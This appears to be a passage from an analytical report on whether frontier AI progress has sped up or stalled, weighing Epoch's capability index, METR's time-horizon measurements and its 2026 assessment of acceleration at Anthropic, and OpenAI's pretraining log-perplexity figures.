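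Epoch found strong evidence that progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up rather than followed a single straight line. The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best across these three measures. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so it is unclear whether progress moved to a faster steady rate or is still accelerating.

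Epoch's choice of curves slightly favoured a finding of acceleration, because only two of the eight could bend downwards and none levelled off gradually. I doubt this changed the main result, since a sharp slowdown would have shown up as a lower slope for reasoning models. But Epoch could have missed a mild slowdown in the last few months of data.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch suggests that this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If so, progress may have been steadier outside the areas that developers trained for. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

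Epoch also warns that the other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. That makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately worked on them. Progress may not have accelerated as much on tasks with no clear right answer.

It is also not certain that reasoning caused the acceleration. Epoch points out that developers started using more inference compute, more reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning within the same few months. In its September table, models without reasoning also appear to have begun improving faster. The best of them gained 2.6 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but almost 9 in the nine and a half months from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. Early scores are very uncertain, but the intervals for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 don't overlap. Something besides written-out reasoning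 probably contributed to the acceleration.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR avoids the problem of arbitrary units by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and Fox explains its three steps in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Researchers first time human experts on tasks that take from a few seconds to many hours. They then have a model attempt the same tasks and estimate how its chance of success falls as the human time increases. Finally, they find the task length at which that chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50 per cent.

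The curve has the same S-shape as the one behind the ECI, and can be written as

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the time a human needs, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6. It would complete 77 per cent of 15-minute tasks, half of the one-hour tasks and 23 per cent of four-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon would be only 12 minutes. None of these figures tells us how long the model itself works, since it may finish an hour of human work in a few minutes.

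A time horizon is in units people understand, but it depends on which tasks METR chose and which people it timed. METR found that the time people took on its software and reasoning tasks strongly predicted whether models succeeded at them. The link may be weaker for office work, which is often less self-contained.

### Why the doubling time depends on the starting date

The doubling times people quote for METR's series vary widely, mainly because they start from different dates. In the figures that Epoch AI reproduces from METR's original series, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a time horizon of 289 minutes. The horizon doubled every 171 days between GPT-4 (March 2023) and Opus 4.5, every 132 days if the count starts at Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), and every 119 days if it starts at o1 (December 2024). Later starting dates give shorter doubling times because they leave out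 more of the slow early period.

*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year (doubling every 110 days or so), compared with about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every 230 days or so). A single trend line fitted to the whole period would fall between these rates and describe neither well. The post predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation and developers can no longer increase it so quickly.

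That prediction soon became hard to check, because METR was running out of sufficiently difficult tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set in January. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models in the original series, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. It did not retest some of the earliest models, partly because they would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated.

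When models saturate a test, an MMLU score flattens out, whereas a time horizon becomes increasingly uncertain. To locate the 50 per cent point, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, the point lies beyond most of the available tasks, and a few lucky or unlucky results can move it by many hours. In the original series, the upper limit of GPT-4's interval was four times the lower limit. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 11 times the lower limit, and the interval ran from under 2 hours to more than 20.

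Globaia reports that the best measured horizon was roughly 17 hours by April 2026, but METR regarded values above 16 hours as unreliable with its existing tasks. The old series therefore gives good evidence of rapid growth through 2025 but very little evidence about what happened after the spring of 2026. A plateau on the chart at that point could have come from the shortage of hard tasks, and a sudden rise could have been noise.

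### What METR changed in November 2026

METR published an update on 20 November to deal with these problems. The post, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

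In one of the new tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who commented on the update, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the poor results on open-ended work.

These results matter to anyone who wants to know what AI can do in research, but they are little evidence for or against a slowdown. Models may be bad at judging philosophical arguments and still be improving at it quickly. To measure any improvement, researchers would need to give the same tasks to older or later models.

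### Objections to METR's chart

*Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin's article in Transformer, challenges how people use the graph. METR's benchmark compares models with humans on software engineering tasks, yet people who share the graph often imply that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That conclusion requires evidence that progress on METR's tasks carries over to other kinds of work, which the graph doesn't provide.

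METR (2025) had made a similar point in its summary of the paper that introduced the method. It acknowledged that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's, and that it was unclear how their rapid progress related to real-world impact. It still thought task length was a useful measure, because models often had the skills for each step but struggled to string long sequences together. I think both points are reasonable. The chart is good evidence that models can complete longer software tasks than before, but poor evidence about when they will be able to do a particular person's job.

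Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's benchmark greatly overstates the length of the research tasks that AI can complete in practice. He thinks tests that a computer can mark automatically tend to favour clear-cut problems over the messy ones people meet at work. As evidence, he cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of task its models could complete at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted.

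Even if Naam is right, growth that falls short of a steep forecast can still be fast, and four months is a short time to detect a change in trend. But his argument shows a weakness that METR's series shares with the ECI and Epoch's mathematics index. All three rely heavily on tasks whose answers are easy to check, where developers have concentrated their training, so a slowdown in other kinds of work could go largely undetected.

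## Do the leading developers show the same pattern?

Epoch's index and METR's time horizons follow whichever model is best at the time, so both could keep rising even if every company but one had stalled. At least two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have kept improving. They progressed at similar rates from 2024 to late 2025, and Anthropic has probably sped up since. Google's progress is harder to quantify.

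The table gives each company's main releases since 2024 and leaves out many smaller models.

| Developer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (May), o1 (December) | GPT-4.5 (February), o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.2 (December) | GPT-5.5 (April), GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | Claude Opus 4 (May), Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February), Claude Mythos Preview (April), Claude Fable 5 (June), Claude Opus 5.5 (September), Claude Fable 5.2 (November) |
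| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro (February), Gemini 2.0 Flash (December) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), Gemini 3 Pro (November) | Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini Neon (both autumn) |

### OpenAI and Google

Epoch's September scores rate OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on one scale. OpenAI's scores rose from about 129 with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 155 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, nearly 17 points a year. Anthropic's rose from 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, about 16 points a year. The small difference between the rates is not meaningful, because GPT-4o's score could be off by several points and the two periods only partly overlap.

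METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. In the figures Lee reports, OpenAI's best horizon rose from 40 minutes with o1 to about 6 hours with GPT-5.2 a year later, doubling roughly every 115 days. Anthropic's doubled every 132 days between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached twice GPT-5.2's horizon within two months, although METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

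OpenAI seems to have kept about the same pace since. It reportedly gained 16.4 points a year from August 2025 on its own version of the ECI. That figure comes from the company, and its points may not be the same size as Epoch's, but it suggests neither a slowdown nor the kind of acceleration METR found at Anthropic.

All three companies have had models that disappointed them. In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that an OpenAI model codenamed Orion and a version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of their developers' hopes, and that Anthropic's timetable for Claude 3.5 Opus was slipping. OpenAI released Orion the following February as GPT-4.5. It scored well above GPT-4o on the ECI but about 5 points below o1, which customers already had. OpenAI's largest model disappointed people even though the company was progressing rapidly, because the bigger gains came from its reasoning models. Anthropic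 never released a Claude 3.5 Opus, but it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

The evidence on Google is mostly releases and people's reactions to them. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro in 2026 and moved on to Gemini 4 Argon. A company may cancel a model because training went badly, but also because a better model is nearly ready or the old one would be unsafe or too expensive to run, so the cancellation alone is weak evidence of a plateau. In late November, Mowshowitz called feedback on Google's Gemini Neon "remarkably positive" in his weekly newsletter (*AI #196*) and noted that Google had joined the recent run of AI-written mathematical proofs. These are signs that Google is still advancing, but they can't show whether it is advancing faster or slower than in 2024.

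### Models that companies hold back

Companies also hold models back for being dangerously capable in some area. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 alongside Project Glasswing, an effort with other companies to address the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz thought the project necessary because this ability had become "quite scary". Such a delay is evidence against a plateau, unlike a delay caused by poor test results, which is evidence for one.

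Internal scores would usually show which kind of delay had occurred, because a model that disappointed its developer would score little better than models already on sale. METR's researchers saw results for three unreleased Anthropic models that outperformed anything the public had used, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript about recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the models' codenames as Models 2, 3 and 4, and says that Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October. The last may simply not have been ready for release.

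Public scores could become a worse guide to progress. On 12 September Dario Amodei asked the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If companies release fewer of their strongest models as a result, public scores may flatten for a while even though the companies could have gone faster, and anyone judging from public models alone would mistake that slowdown for a technical limit.

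### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic comes from unusually close access to the company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic's researchers. METR published its conclusions on 5 November, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints its summary in German. Most of the METR staff involved believed that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3, and the team still disagreed among themselves.

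The most exact figure in the public report is a slope ratio of 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR obtained it from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the system card (the developer's account of a model's tests and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, says that Anthropic combines Epoch's public data with its own, for a total of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic then fits two connected straight lines to the scores, as Epoch did, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's, because few results link the two sets of data, but a ratio of slopes does not depend on the size of a point on the scale.

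Anthropic's published estimates were a little lower than METR's 1.9. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives them as at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the later card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The three estimates are compatible, since the 1.5 is only a lower limit. But METR's 1.9 updates the 1.7 with more data from the same index, so it is not independent confirmation.

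Many researchers had expected less. METR's summary says a clear acceleration would be surprising, because with diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power, some other input would probably have to grow remarkably fast. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, and told readers after the report that he had been seriously wrong.

### Is AI causing the acceleration?

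METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic did use more compute, but it had been increasing its compute all along. Steady growth in compute can help explain why progress continues, but not why it sped up.

METR's best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the causes are additive, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without that use of AI, rather than about 1.9 times.

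AI help probably didn't start the acceleration. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research, after interviewing the people who had made the advances. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd separately calculated that AI was probably not making researchers productive enough to explain the model. METR agrees that other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but its argument concerns the period after that. According to 80,000 Hours, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted so long.

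The timing also fits, since the steeper line begins around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. But the timing is suggestive at best, because anything else that changed at Anthropic that autumn would fit equally well. In an interview, one researcher gave METR a more specific mechanism, saying that colleagues had found promising directions only because they could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. Staff described Claude mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

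In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's strongest internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because faster individuals don't speed up a whole company to the same degree. Amdahl's law, which limits the benefit of extra processor cores, applies here too. If AI made 55 per cent of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole company would work only about twice as fast.

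METR had already criticised this kind of evidence in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also noted that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

### Objections to the 1.9 estimate

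The philosopher Toby Ord accepts that the scores rose faster but thinks part of the rise may be a one-off jump. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring such a jump in ability. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and gained 19 in the past year. Their yearly rate could have risen to 19, or it could have risen to 14 while the larger run added 5 points once. If the yearly rate then held, the models would gain 19 points the next year in the first case but only 14 in the second, unless there was another jump. After allowing for a jump, Ord estimates that the yearly rate rose by a factor of 1.4.

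Ord's alternative is hard to rule out from the public models. Mowshowitz concedes that those models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He argues that internal models trained later rule this out, because their scores kept rising faster than the old rate. Those scores don't refute Ord's estimate, which also includes a faster rate after the jump. 80,000 Hours reports that METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, different benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version still gave a figure near 2. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, adds that the scores were just the part of METR's reasons that Anthropic did not redact, not the main reason for its conclusion.

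Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. In April Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale and found that Mythos had broken the trend for Claude models but not for the industry. By his account, Claude had gone from well below OpenAI's models to slightly above them. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, used Naam's graph to argue that Mythos was not far off trend, and suggested that much of the recent advance came from code interpreters, verification and other tools around the model. Greenblatt questioned whether Naam's comparison was meaningful. Mowshowitz thought it was, but still considered Mythos a break in the trend, because whatever had made earlier Claude models do badly on the index should have lowered Mythos's score too.

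METR also found a smaller speed-up when it compared Anthropic with other companies than when it compared Anthropic with its own past. METR says Anthropic may have been catching up, or its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models were. Catching up could plausibly explain Anthropic's progress up to Mythos, but it explains the summer and autumn of 2026 less well, since Claude Fable 5 already held Epoch's record in June. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check METR's result, expecting to cast doubt on it, but wrote that the result had convinced him.

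METR lists other reasons why it might be wrong. The AECI shares the ECI's bias towards tasks that are easy to check, so Anthropic may have sped up less on messier work. Its models may also have improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make later progress look faster. On the other hand, the index may miss real progress. Scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, yet models have begun to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. METR found no shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of these bottlenecks several times during the assessment and has little confidence in the conclusion.

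### What Anthropic kept secret

Readers cannot properly check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, although METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

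Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors might welcome evidence of rapid progress. METR is more independent, but it has ties to AI companies. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free access to their models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes an arrangement, separate from the 11-week assessment, that gives six METR staff office space and internal access at Anthropic. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

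METR did contradict Anthropic on one important point. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development. Its public report in August said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR concluded that the report understated the acceleration, and 80,000 Hours says that Anthropic's private numbers gave a ratio of 1.97 when METR analysed them. That is below 2, but the uncertainty is far larger than the difference. Anthropic later said in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expected from its next models.

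### Open-weight models and the meaning of close scores

Several companies may reach similar scores because they have all met the same technical limit, or because they use the same methods and copy one another quickly. In the second case, the best model could still be improving rapidly. Siegler suspected something like a shared limit in 2024, but the gap of 2.7 per cent that Stanford HAI found in March 2026 between Anthropic's best model and its Chinese rivals fits either explanation.

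Reasoning models show how fast a method can spread. After OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, Google released an experimental reasoning model in December, DeepSeek published the open-weight R1 in January 2025, and Anthropic added a reasoning mode to Claude in February. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored close to o1 in mathematics and programming, but by then OpenAI had already announced better results for o3.

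Open-weight developers had been further behind in other cases. When Meta released the largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, it described the model as competitive with GPT-4, which was then 16 months old. Two examples are too few to show whether the lag is shrinking, and Meta was catching up with a finished general-purpose model, while DeepSeek was catching up with a new training method. Open-weight developers can also save time by training their models on the answers of stronger ones, a technique called distillation. This may narrow the gap in benchmark scores more than the gap in performance on unfamiliar work.

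Two models' scores can converge even when one stays a fixed time behind the other. Suppose the leading model gains 14 ECI points a year and a rival always reaches the same level six months later, which keeps it 7 points behind. On a benchmark with a discrimination of 0.1 and a difficulty 30 points below the leader's ability, the leader scores 95 per cent and the rival 91. A year later they score 99 and 98. The gap has shrunk from 4 percentage points to 1 because both are nearing the maximum score, although the rival is still six months behind.

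If the leader stopped improving, the rival would catch up within six months and neither would set another record. If the leader doubled its pace, the same six-month delay would leave the rival 14 points behind. Researchers should therefore report both the difference in scores and how many months a rival needs to match a given model, and check whether the leader is still improving on a test it has not saturated. Through late 2026 the record was still rising, so close scores among the followers are poor evidence of a shared ceiling.

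It is harder to tell whether rivals stay close by copying or by making the same discoveries themselves. Anthropic's secrecy about what is speeding up its research offers a partial test. If rivals rely on copying, they should fall further behind while the secrecy lasts. Otherwise, it should make little difference. The test requires scores for unreleased models, because Anthropic's lead could widen inside the company for months before customers saw any sign of it.

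## Did better pretraining stop paying off?

Index scores and time horizons measure finished models, so they combine the gains from pretraining with those from everything developers do afterwards. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for pretraining alone. They suggest that its base models improved little between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and then improved quickly. So people who said in 2024 that pretraining had stalled seem to have been right about OpenAI. But the stall may have happened more because of what OpenAI chose to build than because larger models failed to beat smaller ones.

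### What scaling laws predict

Under the simple power law that OpenAI's researchers published in 2020, loss would fall towards zero as computation grew. No real model could get there, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can know for certain what name a programmer will give a variable. A fuller version of the law adds a floor:

L(C) = L∞ + aC^(−b)

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The other term, aC^(−b), is the reducible loss, which shrinks as the training compute C grows. Researchers estimate L∞, a and b from training runs of different sizes.

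If b is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 11 per cent, because it multiplies that loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891. The table applies this to an invented model family with a floor of 0.5.

| Training compute (first model = 1) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.946 |
| 100 | 0.397 | 0.897 |
| 1,000 | 0.354 | 0.854 |
| 10,000 | 0.315 | 0.815 |

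The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by about 0.05. The fourth lowers it by about 0.04 and takes a thousand times as much extra compute as the first. Halving the reducible loss would take about a million (2^20) times the compute.

A developer could have predicted the last row from the first few, so these diminishing returns are not a sign that pretraining has hit a wall. One sign would be a large model whose loss was clearly higher than predicted.

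Growth in compute and better methods can both offset diminishing returns. A training recipe that reaches a given loss with a tenth of the compute has the same effect as using ten times as much compute, so researchers often combine the two into a single quantity, effective compute.

The value of b depends on how researchers fit the law. The 2020 figure of about 0.05 came from a version without a floor. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a version with a floor, and their constants imply a b of about 0.15 for the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor. Ten times the compute would then cut that part by about 30 per cent. Neither version predicts what a model with a given loss will be able to do, so two people can agree on how much the next run will lower the loss and still disagree about whether to pay for it.

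### The evidence for a stall in 2024 and 2025

People who thought better pretraining had stopped helping pointed mainly to Orion, the OpenAI model that became GPT-4.5. Bloomberg's sources said in November 2024 that it had done poorly on coding questions unlike those in its training, and it disappointed many people after its release the following February. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet (a nickname for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024). He called that "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective, because a very large pretraining run had produced a model that was worse at coding than a smaller one.

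This is good evidence that GPT-4.5 was a commercial disappointment, but weaker evidence about pretraining. Coding ability depends heavily on post-training, which the two companies did differently. A cleaner test would be to give a small and a large base model from the same company identical post-training, including reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5, so defenders of scaling can say the model's potential went unused. Sceptics can answer that if a reasoning version would have been too slow or expensive to run, that is itself a drawback of larger models.

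With GPT-5, OpenAI then broke its pattern of making each main model roughly 100 times larger than the last. Continuing the pattern would have required about 10^27 operations of pretraining compute, but Epoch estimated that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 had. Transformer's article gives two reasons to regard this as a pause: a run that size would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, by You's estimate, and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

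GPT-5 is not evidence of whether a much larger pretraining run would have been worthwhile, because OpenAI didn't attempt one. A company would make that choice if the returns from pretraining had collapsed, but also if they were holding up and reasoning offered more for the money. Even with the smaller run, the finished product improved greatly. Epoch AI found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, each time on the benchmarks that people cared about then.

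### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

Until November 2026, outsiders had to infer the state of pretraining from finished models and leaks. That month Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not to cross them until they could monitor their models better.

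*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate log-perplexity. At each position in the text, the researcher takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then averages these values over all positions. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the values would be 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the log-perplexity would be 1.03. Confident mistakes raise the average most because the model has given the actual next token a very low probability.

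The table lists the levels Pachocki gives in his text and the abilities he links to them. The second column converts each level to a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean, e^(−L)).

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Model | Ability OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation, as in the first ChatGPT |
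| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive use of written-out reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | Recent models | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | One recent model | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| about 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Forecast | Further transformative abilities, not specified |

These differences look small because they are averages per token. Over a 20-token line of code, a model at 0.76 typically gives the correct sequence about 20 times the probability that a model at 0.91 does.

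OpenAI's chart shows 13 models in order of date. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report a fit of two connected straight lines, in which log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Over the three to four years before the break, the slower rate adds up to a fall of only 0.07 to 0.09. That is roughly the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, so between GPT-4 and the break log-perplexity fell more slowly than the average rate suggests. Mowshowitz sees little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and dates the renewed improvement from GPT-5.3.

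GPT-4.5 was an exception. Mowshowitz notes that it scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 14 months later. By this measure, GPT-4.5 had the best base model OpenAI had released up to then, even though it had done much to persuade people that scaling was over. OpenAI went back to weaker base models for most of the following year. The larger training run did lower the loss, but only OpenAI could check whether it lowered it by as much as the company's scaling law had predicted, because OpenAI has not published the prediction.

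If the recent rate held, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the earlier rate, the same progress would take roughly three years.

### How far the series can be trusted

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, could have distorted the flat part of the chart. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually needs fewer tokens for the same text, so each token carries more information and is harder to predict. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's log-perplexity is 0.91 per token, for a total loss of 910. If the new tokenizer needs only 950 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well will score 910/950, or about 0.96, which is 0.05 worse.

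An uncorrected change of that size would have hidden real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and exaggerated the later acceleration. Adding 0.05 of hidden progress to the slow period would raise its rate from 0.022 to roughly 0.037 a year, making the later rate about 4 times as high instead of 7. The tokenizer change could not explain why the models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 improved so little, or why the loss then fell so fast, unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

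Developers can avoid the problem by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same under any tokenizer. This measure is called bits per byte, and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested using it to compare companies.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who also questioned the size of Anthropic's speed-up, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Every model is tested on the same text, so a hard passage will shift all their scores in the same direction, which limits how much a small sample can distort the comparison. The distortion would be greater if the sample happened to suit the newer models.

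That could happen in several ways. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training mix as one source of pretraining gains. A developer that raised that share would lower the model's loss on code without necessarily improving it at anything else. Newer models were also trained on more recent code, which may include libraries and conventions that appear in the snapshot but did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. And if OpenAI trained on its own later code, some of that code may closely resemble the held-out files. There is no evidence that any of these caused the drop, but a chart based on one company's code cannot rule them out.

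Results on other kinds of text would help, because two models can score almost the same on one kind and differ clearly on another. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, reports results for the open-weight base models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra. On Magic's private code, they are almost level, at 0.202 and 0.203 bits per byte. On held-out mathematical reasoning, Nemotron is clearly better, at 0.619 against DeepSeek's 0.678.

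Pachocki says he chose the internal codebase because it gives the numbers OpenAI relies on most. That is a reason to think the company takes them seriously, but outsiders cannot repeat the test without OpenAI's help. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same text with the same tokenizer and reported 0.819, which Suleyman described as similar to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. OpenAI's recent scores are more believable now that a second developer has reached a similar level, but Microsoft's result does not verify the scores from the flat years.

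The claim that pretraining paused and then recovered so far rests on one company's account of its own models. A similar series from another developer would be a stronger check. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic to publish one, but acknowledges that securities law may prevent this until mid-December, after its share sale.

### Loss levels and abilities

Pachocki's claim that lower loss brings surprising new abilities has less support than the series. He acknowledges that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. OpenAI matched the levels to the abilities afterwards, and over the same years it was also improving its post-training, tools and use of inference compute. Mowshowitz accepts that the mathematical results arrived with the model at 0.76 but doubts that this proves the lower loss caused them, because everything about the models tends to improve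 over time.

OpenAI could test the claim by applying its 2026 post-training to an older base model. If that model still failed at the open mathematical problems, much of the improvement would be due to the better base model. Pachocki does not report such an experiment.

A low loss also does not prove that a model is accurate, a point that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes to Google DeepMind researchers. A model that had learned to predict a common misconception word for word would score well on text that contained it.

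The years of flat loss are evidence against any simple link between loss and ability. OpenAI's best score on Epoch's index rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro, while the loss of the underlying base models hardly changed. Pachocki accepts that written-out reasoning adds a great deal of ability without lowering perplexity. He argues that reasoning draws out abilities that pretraining already put there, so a better base model gives later training more to work with. That is plausible, but it makes loss a measure of potential, and the progress customers saw between 2023 and 2025 came largely from using more of the potential that GPT-4's generation already had.

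### A pause in pretraining

If the series is sound, Newport's account of a shift from pretraining to post-training was largely correct for OpenAI up to the end of 2025. Sutskever's 2024 remark that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued fits the series less well, because GPT-4.5, which came later, lowered the loss. Neither man could have known about the 2026 recovery. OpenAI's loss started to improve again after about three years, whereas processor clock speeds have stayed flat for two decades.

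OpenAI plotted loss against date, but a scaling law relates loss to compute, so the figures do not show that returns on pretraining ever fell below what a scaling law predicts. If a company trains several base models with similar effective compute, their losses should be similar. Raschka takes the series as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, but would still like to see it plotted against training compute, which would largely settle the question.

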